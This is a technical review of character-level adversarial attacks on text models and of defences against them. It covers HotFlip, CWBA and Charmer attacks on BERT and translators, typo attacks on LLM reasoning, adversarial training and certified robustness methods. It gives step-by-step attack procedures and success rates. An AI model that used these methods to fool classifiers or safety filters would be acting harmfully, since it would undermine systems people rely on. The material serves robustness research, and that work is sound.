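Liu and colleagues also asked people to find and correct the altered words, which Ebrahimi and colleagues had not done in the HotFlip study. For AG News, three judges found 93.4% of the altered words and corrected 82.4%. Their accuracy at labelling the items fell from 90.3% to 80.8%, a much larger drop than the 1.78 points in the HotFlip study. Seventeen edits had made some items harder to understand.

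CWBA needs far fewer edits when it only has to change the label of one word or name. In one example, changing "French" to "Fr€nch" made BERT label it as an organisation instead of a nationality. On a standard collection of news texts with labelled names, the attack changed 87.5% of the labels with an average of 2.9 edits per name.

### Searching for letters without a gradient

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their black-box attack Charmer. They use the name expansion for the step that turns "Hello" into "␣H␣e␣l␣l␣o␣", and contraction for the later removal of the empty characters. A single replacement between the two makes each edit:

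| Slot | Old character | New character | After contraction | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | e | a | Hallo | Replacement |
| 11 | ␣ | o | Helloo | Insertion |
| 6 | l | ␣ | Helo | Deletion |
| 8 | l | ␣ | Helo | Deletion |

The last two rows give the same word, so some edits have more than one representation. Every text at an edit distance of 1 has at least one representation.

In each round, the attack tests every slot by putting a space there, or by emptying the slot if it already holds a space. It keeps the best 20 slots, tries every character in each, and applies the most damaging edit. The rounds continue until the classifier's answer is wrong or the budget runs out.

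The loss is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the right one, so the attack has succeeded once the loss rises above zero. On AG News, the alphabet has 82 characters and the attack can also empty a slot, so the best 20 slots give 20 × 83 = 1,660 texts to try. A text of 200 characters also needs 401 slot tests, so each edit takes 2,061 forward passes.

Keeping 20 slots allows for the possibility that the slot where a space does the most damage may not be the best one for a letter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried keeping between 1 and 70 slots on film reviews that averaged 214, and the success rate with a single edit rose little after 20. Choosing the same number of slots at random worked much worse. The test with spaces took only about a quarter of a second per text.

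Charmer most often inserted punctuation marks, such as brackets, commas and dollar signs. In news items, the edits tended to come near the beginning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because most items start with a headline, which the classifier may rely on heavily.

### The same classifier, with and without gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested CWBA and Charmer on a public BERT classifier for AG News. They also tested a 2019 search by Pruthi and colleagues that looks for the best character change at each step without first shortlisting positions. The search follows strict limits, such as never editing a word twice.

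| Attack | Uses gradients | Success | Edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWBA | Yes | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
| Projected gradient ascent | Yes | 86.94% | 7.33 | 8.15 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | No | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
| Charmer, one slot | No | 95.86% | 4.85 | **3.12** |
| Charmer, 20 slots | No | **98.51%** | **3.68** | 8.74 |

Charmer succeeded more often than CWBA, with fewer than a quarter as many edits and in a twentieth of the time. The difference was similar on RoBERTa, where Charmer's success rate was 96.88% and CWBA's was 81.39%.

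CWBA did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own test, where the fall in accuracy amounts to a success rate of about 97%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues may have run it properly but used a classifier or news items that were harder to attack, since DeepWordBug also succeeded less often in their test, at 60.5% compared with about 75%.

The large difference in time is probably because each of CWBA's gradient steps depends on the result of the previous one, while Charmer can run its 1,660 candidates together on a graphics card. The amount of computation is unlikely to be the cause. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, CWBA's 1,800 pairs of passes equal about 5,400 forward passes, fewer than the roughly 7,600 Charmer needs for an average attack on a 200-character text.

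CWBA's design also explains part of the difference in edits. It starts with two words and replaces whole pieces of them, so it can't stop after a single edit. Its loss favors further changes until the wrong category leads by seven points, which makes that category about 1,100 times as probable as the right one. Charmer stops as soon as the predicted category changes. The comparison with CWBA is therefore a poor test of gradient guidance in general.

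### A fairer test of the gradient

The projected gradient ascent in the table is a better test. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed it as a variant of Charmer, and describe it in an appendix. It chooses among the same kinds of edits, but uses a gradient to decide which one to apply:

1. Tokenize every candidate text and look up its embeddings, adding zeros at the end of the shorter ones.
2. Give each text a weight, and run the model on the weighted average of all the embeddings.
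3. Use the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss rises.
4. Project the weights back to the nearest set of values that are not negative and add up to 1, and repeat from step 2.
5. Choose the text with the largest weight.

This variant was only slightly faster than Charmer on AG News, needed twice as many edits, and failed on 13% of the items, compared with 1.5% for Charmer. It saved more time on some other datasets. On RTE, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, it took 0.65 seconds, compared with 2.50 for Charmer, but its success rate was 72.6%, compared with Charmer's 97.0%.

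One reason is that the average of the candidates doesn't correspond to any text, so the weights that raise its loss most may not identify the most damaging edit. Tokenization probably makes this worse, because changing one letter can shift the tokens after it, whereas in a model that reads characters the other letters stay in place. For example, "boston wins" and "bosfon wins" have different numbers of tokens, so their average combines "boston" with "bo" and "wins" with "sf".

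The result is evidence against this way of using gradients, but not against every way of using them. The variant relies on the final weights and never runs the model on a shortlist of the best texts, a step that greatly improves other gradient attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest combining the variant's speed with Charmer's success rate.

### What gradients can still contribute

For subword models, gradients seem more useful for choosing which word to edit than for choosing the right letter. In CWBA, choosing words by gradient instead of at random lowered the classifier's accuracy from 54.2% to 3.2%. One backward pass ranks every word in the text, while Charmer uses 401 forward passes to rank the slots of a 200-character text.

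If a gradient replaced all 401 passes, the full version of Charmer would still need 1,660 per edit, a saving of 19%. The version that keeps one slot needs 484 passes, so it would save 83%. The real savings would be smaller because a gradient ranks tokens but not the slots inside them, so the attacker would still have to test some slots.

A coarse ranking may be good enough, though. To attack Llama 2-Chat 7B, Abad Rocamora and colleagues first masked each token in turn to find the ten most important, then tested only 40 slots in those tokens. This cut the time per text on film reviews from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds, while the success rate stayed at about 95.5%. A gradient might identify the important tokens faster, but they did not test this.

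The attack in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to find the most influential words in a question, makes random typos in them, and keeps the version that most raises the probability that the model refuses to answer. The typos are common ones, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a letter. With four edits per question, Mistral-7B's average score on three reasoning tests fell by 11.9 points, compared with 2.6 for random typos.

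Questions altered to fool Mistral-7B also lowered the average score of Vicuna-33B, a larger model that the attack had not used, by 9.7 points. Random typos lowered it by 0.6. Both models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the random attacker didn't use the gradient and also didn't get to try several typos and keep the best. A fairer control would choose words at random but test as many typos as the attack does.

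The tokenizer hinders attackers much less if they are willing to replace whole tokens. The same first-order score, applied to tokens, became a standard part of later attacks on language models, including those in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026).

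## Training models to resist character edits, and proving that they do

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked texts, and HotFlip made it practical for character edits by generating those texts quickly. This training makes models harder to fool but doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, so other researchers have developed defences whose strength they can prove.

### The training loop

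Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on clean text. Adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss on the most damaging text an attacker could produce:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max over allowed edits J(x′, y) ]

Here x′ is the edited text and y is the correct answer. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues worked through the news items in batches of 64:

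1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the clean texts.
2. Use the gradient to choose the best flips in each text, and apply them all at once.
3. Add the attacked texts to the batch, and update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Attack the next batch using the new weights.

New attacks have to be generated throughout training because each update changes which letters the model is sensitive to. Attacked texts made before training would soon no longer contain the most damaging edits.

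The training loop needs a fast attack because the classifier trained on 108,000 news items for up to 25 rounds, which means as many as 2.7 million attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, or 40 in a text of 200. A beam search of width 10 would need about 400 forward and 400 backward passes to choose those 40 flips. At the speed assumed earlier, a thousand forward passes per second, the attacks alone would take more than five weeks. The one-shot attack needs only one forward and one backward pass per text, so the attacks would take a little over two hours.

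### The news classifier after training

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip training with two other methods. One added texts with random character changes to the batches. The other, adapted from earlier work on words, shifted the character embeddings slightly in a direction that raised the loss. The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type.

| Training | Error on clean items | Attack success |
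|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | **7.65%** | **69.32%** |

Training on random edits barely helped, because the classifier is seldom sensitive to a random edit and so most of its weaknesses remained. Embedding noise changes the embeddings in directions the classifier is sensitive to, but the resulting embeddings don't correspond to real letters. Its results fell between those of the other two methods.

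HotFlip training also led to about 47 fewer mistakes in 7,600 clean items. This is welcome because defences often reduce accuracy, but Ebrahimi and colleagues give only one figure per method and don't report how much results varied across training runs, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

The attack still succeeds against the trained classifier 69.32% of the time, and Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable. They attribute it mainly to the classifier being trained on one-shot flips but tested against a beam search. Both attacks used only flips, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would resist insertions and deletions.

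### Translators trained on attacked sentences

For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on all four types of edit (flips, insertions, deletions and swaps). In each round, they used the gradient to choose one edit for every word of every sentence. They mixed the four types in the proportions found in collections of real spelling errors, where single edits of these types account for 70% of errors in French, 80% in German and 64% in Czech.

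The translation models had to be trained on clean sentences as well as edited ones to keep a good score on clean text, although some work on images had suggested training on attacked inputs alone. Training took three times as long as usual, which is consistent with running three pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one: one pair to find the edits, one to learn from the clean sentence and one to learn from the edited sentence.

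The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation. Each row is a model, and each column after the first is a kind of damage to the test sentences.

| Trained on | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Shuffled letters | Random edits | Gradient edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Natural errors | 26.35 | **33.23** | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 | 15.16 |
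| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
| Gradient edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | **32.72** | **31.94** | 27.40 |
| Natural, keyboard and shuffled | 34.55 | 30.74 | **32.82** | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| Gradient, natural and shuffled | **37.81** | 30.27 | 29.36 | **34.42** | 32.00 | 30.01 | **32.30** |

(The published average for the first row is 15.95, which doesn't match the other figures in that row.)

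Under the gradient attack, the score of the model trained only on clean text falls from 37.54 to 5.36, while the score of the model trained on gradient edits falls only from 37.15 to 31.94. Training on these edits also helps in the other two languages, raising the score under attack from 5.50 to 26.51 for German and from 5.93 to 19.42 for Czech.

The gradient column makes the comparison with random training look clearer than it is. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model trained on another kind of noise, they added that noise to the test sentences before making the gradient edits. The randomly trained model therefore scored 13.60 on sentences with both random and gradient edits, while the model trained on gradient edits scored 31.94 on sentences with gradient edits alone. The random-edits column is a fairer test, and there the two models did about equally well, with 32.72 for gradient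 training and 32.62 for random training. The gradient-trained model was also 2.7 points better on clean text. Training on the worst edits seems to have prepared the model for milder ones too.

Shuffling all the letters of a word does far more damage than one edit, and the model trained on gradient edits scored only 7.78 on shuffled text. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore trained another model on a mixture in which half of the noisy sentences had gradient edits and half had natural errors or shuffled letters. They call it an ensemble, though it appears to be a single model. Its average of 32.30 was the highest by almost five points, and it also had the best average in German and Czech. The average somewhat overstates its robustness, because the training mixture included three of the five kinds of damage in the test.

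These translators were all tested with the same one-shot attack used in their training, whereas the news classifier was tested with a stronger search than the attack used in its training. The 31.94 is therefore closer to a best case than the classifier's 69.32%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the trained translators only with untargeted attacks, so it is unclear whether training makes it harder for an attacker to remove a "not" or a name from a translation.

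### Training BERT against single edits

Subword models have no character gradients, so developers have to find training edits another way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer, their gradient-free search, to make one edit to each training text. This takes hundreds of forward passes for a typical film review, so they trained for only one epoch on a collection of reviews. The training objective rewards correct answers and penalises any difference between the model's answers to the clean and edited versions.

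They compared this with training on TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. The last two columns give the success rates of a one-edit Charmer attack and of TextFooler, which replaces words.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-edit attack | Word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Charmer | 87.20% | **20.34%** | 95.17% |
| TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | **71.36%** |

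Training against character edits did not protect the model against word replacement, and training against token replacement made it slightly easier to fool by changing a letter. A model that resists one kind of attack may therefore remain just as vulnerable to the other.

The gain in the second row is large even after accounting for the loss of clean accuracy. If the success rates count only reviews that the model first classified correctly, as is usual, accuracy under a one-edit attack rose from about 33% to 69%. Some of the five-point drop on clean text may not come from the defence, because the standard figure matches that of a public BERT model that other people trained in a different way.

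As with the translators, the same attack produced the edits used for training and testing. The test also allowed only one edit, and that limit matters a great deal, since Charmer fooled the undefended model on every review when it could make up to ten.

### Choosing the worst edit during fine-tuning

Cohen and colleagues found a much cheaper way to choose the edit, which they published in June 2026. Their method, SDBN-h, works while a developer fine-tunes a subword model, that is, adapts an existing model to a new task. It uses the gradient to choose among misspellings but not to create them:

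1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the clean text x, which gives the gradient g for the token embeddings.
2. Pick one type of edit at random. The types are deletion, insertion, a swap, a doubled letter, a change of case, a letter that sounds similar and a Cyrillic letter that looks similar.
3. Make that edit at every position in turn, which gives one misspelled version z for each character.
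4. Tokenize each version, look up its embeddings E(z), and score it as g · (E(z) − E(x)).
5. Train on the version with the highest score.

The score is HotFlip's first-order estimate, applied to the whole text at once. A 40-character question has about 40 versions, and scoring them takes only tokenization, table lookups and multiplication. In each batch, Cohen and colleagues choose misspellings for some texts this way and shift the embeddings of the others slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Choosing the misspellings added very little time. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a batch took 171 milliseconds, compared with 163 when every text had its embeddings shifted and 116 for ordinary fine-tuning.

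They tested it on BLESS, a task that asks how two words are related, using a DeBERTa-v3 model and 1,000 training examples.

| Test text | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shifted embeddings only | SDBN-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.81% | 89.83% | 89.61% |
| Deleted letter | 60.67% | 60.84% | **65.14%** |
| Swapped letters | 56.82% | 57.22% | **62.80%** |
| Doubled letter | 68.51% | 68.66% | **72.54%** |

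SDBN-h gained four to six points on misspelled text and lost almost nothing on clean text. Shifting the embeddings alone had no clear effect. This supports Cohen and colleagues' explanation that training on slight shifts doesn't prepare the model for a misspelling that splits a token, because such a misspelling moves the embeddings much further.

That explanation also raises a doubt about step 4, because the first-order estimate is least reliable over long distances. For a related method, in which another language model writes the altered texts, Cohen and colleagues run the model on every version rather than trust the gradient. They consider single-character edits small enough for the estimate, but report that many of these edits land far from the original.

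The BLESS table doesn't show whether using the gradient to choose edit positions helped. None of the other methods in the table trained on misspelled text, so SDBN-h might have gained as much from edits at random positions. A version trained on random edits would be the natural control. The test noise was also random, and it used types of edit that had appeared in training. HotFlip's results suggest that training on worst-case edits should work better than training on random ones, but they come from a character-level model tested against an attacker that searched for damaging edits.

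### Correcting the spelling first

Another approach is to correct the input before the model processes it. A typo corrector is a separate network that predicts each intended word from its letters and passes the result to the classifier. The same corrector can protect many models without retraining them.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested the strongest published corrector on six language tasks. The attacker could make one edit to each word but could not change its first or last letter. Even with these limits, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed versions. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

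| System | Clean text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Word clusters, then BERT | 76.1% | **71.3%** |

The last row shows Jones and colleagues' own defence. A well-chosen typo can make a corrector guess the wrong word, so they avoid guessing by giving the same code to words that people could confuse. They took the 100,000 most frequent words and linked any two that share a possible typo, as "at" and "aunt" share "aut". Putting every chain of linked words into one cluster would make typos nearly harmless but also merge many unrelated words. Their better version splits some clusters, keeping frequent words apart where this weakens protection only slightly. BERT then receives, in place of each word, the most frequent word in its cluster.

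This makes an exact check possible. A review may have a huge number of misspelled versions, but most of them produce the same few codes. For 66% of the film reviews, every allowed version gave BERT the same input. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the model on every possible input, so the 71.3% is the true accuracy against every attack of this kind. The first three attack figures are only upper limits, because a better search might lower them. The method lowered accuracy on clean text by about ten points.

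The guarantee covers only the listed edits. As described earlier, this defence failed once Charmer could use characters other than lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also lifted the other four limits separately. The table gives Charmer's success rates on film reviews.

| Limit lifted | Success against the typo corrector | Success against word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
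| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First letter stays | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last letter stays | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No edits to words under four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |

The collapse probably comes from how the clusters handle unfamiliar strings. If a string isn't an allowed typo of any known word, the defence replaces it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Adding an exclamation mark to "terrible" makes "terri!ble", which isn't an allowed typo, so one edit can hide the most important word of the review from BERT. A filter could strip punctuation from inside words, but the attacker could change first letters instead, which worked on 88.93% of the reviews.

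The two results are compatible. The proof by Jones and colleagues holds for a set of typos that they chose because readers cope with them easily. But an attacker has no reason to stay within that set, and readers can also easily understand some edits outside it, such as "terri!ble".

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Testing every allowed edit gives a very different picture of a trained model's robustness. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for a small convolutional network that reads film reviews letter by letter. To make a complete search possible, they allowed at most three keyboard typos per review and one possible replacement for each character, which still gave up to 1,436,026 versions of a review.

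| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against HotFlip | Accuracy against every allowed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip | 79.0% | **74.9%** | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | **73.1%** |

HotFlip training taught the model to resist the typos that HotFlip picks but left it vulnerable to others. The test also used HotFlip to pick typos, so the drop of only four points under attack made the training look more effective than it was. The exhaustive check found that about two thirds of the reviews that survived HotFlip had some other combination of typos that changed the answer. In "you've seen them a million times", for example, HotFlip had missed that changing "seen" to "sern" was enough.

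The difference was smaller on news items with up to two typos, where accuracy was 85.5% against HotFlip and 81.6% against every allowed text. The difference depends on the task and on how many edits the attacker can choose from, so a tester can't correct an attack result by subtracting a fixed amount.

The last row comes from a method that proves robustness without trying every text. Huang and colleagues run the first layer on each version of the text with one typo and record the range of each output. If one typo can lower an output by at most 0.2 or raise it by at most 0.3, three typos can lower it by at most 0.6 or raise it by at most 0.9. They then carry these ranges through the rest of the network with interval arithmetic. For example, a number between 1 and 3 minus a number between −1 and 2 must lie between −1 and 4. If the correct category's lowest possible score is above every other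 category's highest possible score, no allowed combination of typos can change the answer.

The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the numbers as varying independently. In an ordinary network, they soon become too wide to prove anything. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained the network to score well in the worst case, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. They used shallow networks and expect the ranges to widen with more layers. Their method also covers only replacements.

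### Certificates from a limit on the rate of change

A proof that a model resists edits is called a certificate. For a given text, it sets a radius and guarantees that no change within that radius alters the model's answer, however the attacker finds the change. *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate for large language models, measures this radius in changed words or tokens rather than letters.

LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2025, counts character insertions, deletions and replacements. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. Let the margin be the score of the correct category minus the score of a rival. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then

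certified edits = margin / G, rounded down

Suppose a classifier gives a news item a score of 5.0 for World, the correct category. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| Rival | Score | Margin | G | Margin / G | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Science/Technology | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Sports | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4 |

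The certificate has to hold against every rival class, so the radius for this item is 2. Science/Technology sets this limit, even though Business has the higher score, because a single edit can reduce the margin over Science/Technology by more. Three edits could change that margin by up to 4.5, which is more than its original value of 3.6. The certificate therefore can't rule out that three edits would fool the classifier, though they might not.

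G is a product of one limit for each layer. For a classifier with a single convolutional layer, the three factors are:

- **Embeddings:** the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one embedding, and a replacement exchanges one for another.
- **Convolution:** the sizes of the filter weights, added up over the width of the filter, because one letter falls within several neighbouring stops of the filter.
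- **Output:** the size of the difference between the final weights for the two categories.

In the example, the factors for Business could be 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.8. After the first layer, the text is a sequence of lists of numbers rather than letters, so ordinary edit distance no longer applies. LipsLev uses a generalised version, in which inserting or deleting a list adds to the distance according to the list's size, and replacing one adds to it according to the distance between the two lists.

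Multiplying the limits assumes every layer reacts as strongly as it can to the same edit. That rarely happens, so G is usually too high and the radius too small, but the certificate is never wrong.

Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. In one film-review classifier with 87.2% accuracy, G was 129, and no review had a margin large enough to certify even one edit. Adding a penalty for a high G either left almost no reviews certified or pushed the classifier towards giving every review the same answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead divide each layer's output by that layer's limit throughout training, so G can never exceed 1. This certified 7.2% of the reviews, but accuracy on clean text fell to 66.6%.

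The results were better on AG News, where the most accurate LipsLev classifier got 74.80% of clean items right. The table gives the share of items that were both correct and safe by each measure.

| Edits allowed | Survived Charmer | Survived every possible edit | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | Too slow to compute | 13.93% |

With one edit, Charmer missed almost nothing that the exhaustive check found. A failed Charmer attack was therefore good evidence that an item was safe, unlike HotFlip's failures on film reviews, but it took the exhaustive check to establish this. LipsLev certified a little under two thirds of the safe items. With two edits, the true share of safe items is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

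LipsLev's advantage is speed. The exhaustive check had to run the classifier on as many as 85,686 versions of an item and took 29 seconds on average, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also extended interval bounds to insertions and deletions, but the extension works for only one edit. It was slightly slower than the exhaustive check and certified 29.10%.

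Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one letter matters less in them. On 50 articles from a fake-news collection, LipsLev certified up to 75.33% at two edits. The method seems most useful for long texts and easy tasks, where the margin is already large.

LipsLev is much less useful for current language models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of Lipschitz-based certificates, describes it as a method for convolutional text classifiers, and the LipsLev experiments used networks with one convolutional layer. Tokenizers are an obstacle because changing one letter can alter several tokens. Standard transformers are another because the method divides the classifier's margin by its Lipschitz constant, and they have no finite one.

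### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the model as a black box. It deletes symbols at random from many copies of a text, runs the model on each copy, and picks the most common category. Suppose each symbol has a probability p of deletion, and an attacker has replaced r symbols. With probability pʳ, a copy loses all the replaced symbols and matches a copy of the original text with the same deletions. The attack can therefore change the share of copies assigned to any category by at most 1 − pʳ.

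If the deletion rate p is 0.9, two replacements can change a category's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A category with 75% of the votes would keep at least 56% and still win. Three replacements could lower its share by 27 points to 48%, so this text has a radius of 2. However, the model has to recognise the topic from a tenth of the text. A lower deletion rate keeps more of the text but shrinks the radius.

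*AdaptDel* (2025) uses deletion alone to certify against insertions, deletions and replacements. Unlike LipsLev's certificates, its certificates hold only with high probability, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of copies. They also count edits to the tokenizer's output, so if the symbols are subword tokens, one misspelling can use up several of the edits the radius allows.

Running the model on many copies of every text takes a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) starts from a deletion certificate published in 2024 and develops a substitute that needs less compute but carries some risk of approving an unsafe text.

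## Why character-reading models proved fragile

Changing a few chosen letters was enough to cause errors in character-reading models, even though researchers had expected these models to handle misspellings well. To find out why, Ebrahimi and colleagues examined the CharCNN-LSTM at the stage after it converts a word's letters into a list of numbers but before it processes the surrounding words.

### Where a misspelled word ends up

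In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit to each of eight words and listed the words whose representations were then closest by cosine similarity. The representations came from the output of the highway layers. The table's last column gives the edit distance from each misspelling to the first word listed, while the original word is always one edit away.

| Word | After the edit | Closest words | Edits to the first one |
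|---|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task | 6 |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum | 3 |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals | 1 |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent | 1 |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips | 1 |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts | 1 |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered | 1 |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits | 1 |

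For their table, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose words whose original spelling was not among the five nearest neighbours after the edit, and they don't say how many words they searched to find them. The table therefore shows that one edit can move a word next to unrelated words, but not that this usually happens. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite for "looooook", which their model placed next to "look".

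Some of the eight are also poor evidence of a fault. "Hips" is a different word from "ships", so a good model should place it elsewhere. "Loral" is one edit from "local", "moral" and "coral", and a person who saw it alone would have no strong reason to choose "local". The same is true of "taln", "llps", "actr" and "owered". This part of the network processes each word alone, so it can't use the rest of the sentence to resolve the ambiguity. The clear failures are "pas!t" and "yoTu", where the original word is much closer in spelling than anything the network placed nearby.

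The width of the filters may explain part of those failures. The news classifier's filters were six characters wide, so one changed letter affects at most six of a filter's positions, but in a short word that is nearly every position that covers any letters. The model that Kim and colleagues trained also had narrower filters, which could still detect "pa" and "as" in "pas!t". If filter width is the reason, the weakness comes from one design choice rather than from reading characters in general.

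In his dissertation, Ebrahimi describes deletions as more benign than other edits, because the shortened word often keeps its prefix or tense. "Actr" stays near "acting" and "actress", and "owered" stays near other verbs in the past tense. His attacks on the news classifier fit this. On items of up to 25 words, he allowed the attacker only one type of edit at a time:

| Edit type | Correct items that became wrong | Average edits |
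|---|---|---|
| Flip | 99.39% | 3.64 |
| Insertion | 82.92% | 3.95 |
| Deletion | 79.26% | 4.69 |

An attacker can delete a given letter in only one way but can flip it to dozens of others, which could explain the gap between the first and last rows. It doesn't explain the gap between flips and insertions, since an attacker has just as many letters to choose from when inserting. One possible reason for that gap is that a flip removes a correct letter and adds a wrong one, while an insertion leaves the correct letters in place. The gradient may also estimate the effect of insertions less accurately.

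### Chosen edits against random ones

In the HotFlip poster, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the average squared distance between a word's representation before and after an edit, at the output of the convolution and after the highway layers. At both points, edits chosen by gradient moved the representation much further than random ones did.

This shows that the damage starts in the part of the network that reads letters, before the recurrent layers combine the words. That is partly to be expected, because an edit can affect the classifier's answer only by changing the word's representation, so a method that picks the most damaging edits will tend to pick those that change the representation a lot. A long distance also doesn't mean that the representation is now close to another word's, because it could have moved into an empty region.

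The results for random edits suggest that the network tolerates most typos fairly well. In the Soweto item, where "mooP" caused a misclassification, changing "township" to "townshiq" only lowered the classifier's confidence in World from 57% to 52%. When Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the beam search but replaced the gradients with random numbers, the success rate was only 6.2%, compared with 2.7% for purely random edits. Any explanation of the fragility therefore has to account for why a few chosen edits succeed when nearly all random ones fail.

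### The dense-space argument

Ebrahimi blames the way a character-aware model represents words. His argument has four steps:

1. A word-level model looks each word up in a table and gives every unknown spelling the same "unknown" symbol.
2. A character-aware model computes a representation for any string of letters, including strings that are not words.
3. The space of representations is therefore more densely filled.
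4. In a denser space, a small edit is more likely to make the model misbehave.

Character edits also cause word-level models to fail, but in a different way. If an edit changes "local" to "loral", a word-level model can't mistake it for "moral", but it still loses the word "local". A news classifier can often do without one word, but a translation model that loses a name or a "not" makes a serious mistake.

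The second step is true by construction. An alphabet of 70 characters allows about 576 trillion eight-character strings, while a word table might have 50,000 rows.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because density depends on where the network puts the misspellings, not on how many there are. A perfect spelling corrector would also accept all 576 trillion strings, but it would give "local", "lodal" and "locxl" the same representation, so the space would be no more crowded than a word table's. The news classifier also had plenty of room to keep misspellings apart, since it described each word with 1,000 numbers. Ebrahimi gives no measurement of density. A direct test would take a random sample of words, make every possible flip in each, and count how often the original remained the nearest word.

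Changing one character can make a model treat a word as a different word. In one attack on a translation model, changing the German "Kapitän" (captain) to "KapiLän" changed the translation from "captain" to "Kabila", a name that looks similar to the misspelling. In another, changing "Buches" (book) to "Bnches" produced the translation "pot". Random edits had little success against the classifier, which shows that most edits don't cause a confusion that changes its output.

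Ebrahimi also tested whether edits that fooled one network would fool another. He took altered news items that had fooled the CharCNN-LSTM and gave them to the convolutional network of Zhang and colleagues, which also reads characters. Its error rate was 12.20%, compared with 9.63% for the same number of random flips and 9.07% for clean text. If certain misspellings looked like other words to any network that reads characters, the error rate should have been much higher. The result suggests that the weak points depend mostly on the weights each network learned. It is not conclusive, because the second network reads a text as one long string and never builds separate representations of words.

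Translation and classification also differ more than we would expect from this argument. The translation models used the same kind of character-reading front end as the classifier. Yet Ebrahimi rates translation as highly sensitive to every type of edit, including random ones, and classification as highly sensitive only to white-box attacks. He also observed much larger gradients at the characters in the translation experiments. The shared front end can't explain this difference, so the task and the rest of the network must matter too.

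### Clean training as the cause

The rival explanation is that these models failed because they were trained only on clean text. If "loral" does not appear in its training data, a classifier gets no signal about where to place the string in its representation space. Its training loss is low as long as "local", "moral" and "coral" have useful positions, regardless of where the strings between them end up.

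Adversarial training directly tests whether the architecture causes the fragility, because it changes only the training. It lowered the success rate of attacks on the news classifier from 98% to 69% and restored most of the French translation model's score under attack. A model that reads characters therefore doesn't have to be as fragile as the original ones. The remaining 69% success rate could reflect a limit of the architecture, or only the weaker attack search used in training.

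In an early version of the HotFlip experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers in the word representations to zero during training so that later layers can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout helped less, and the attack still succeeded 93.59% of the time. The classifier seems to need training on misspelled text, for which general training on imperfect representations is a poor substitute.

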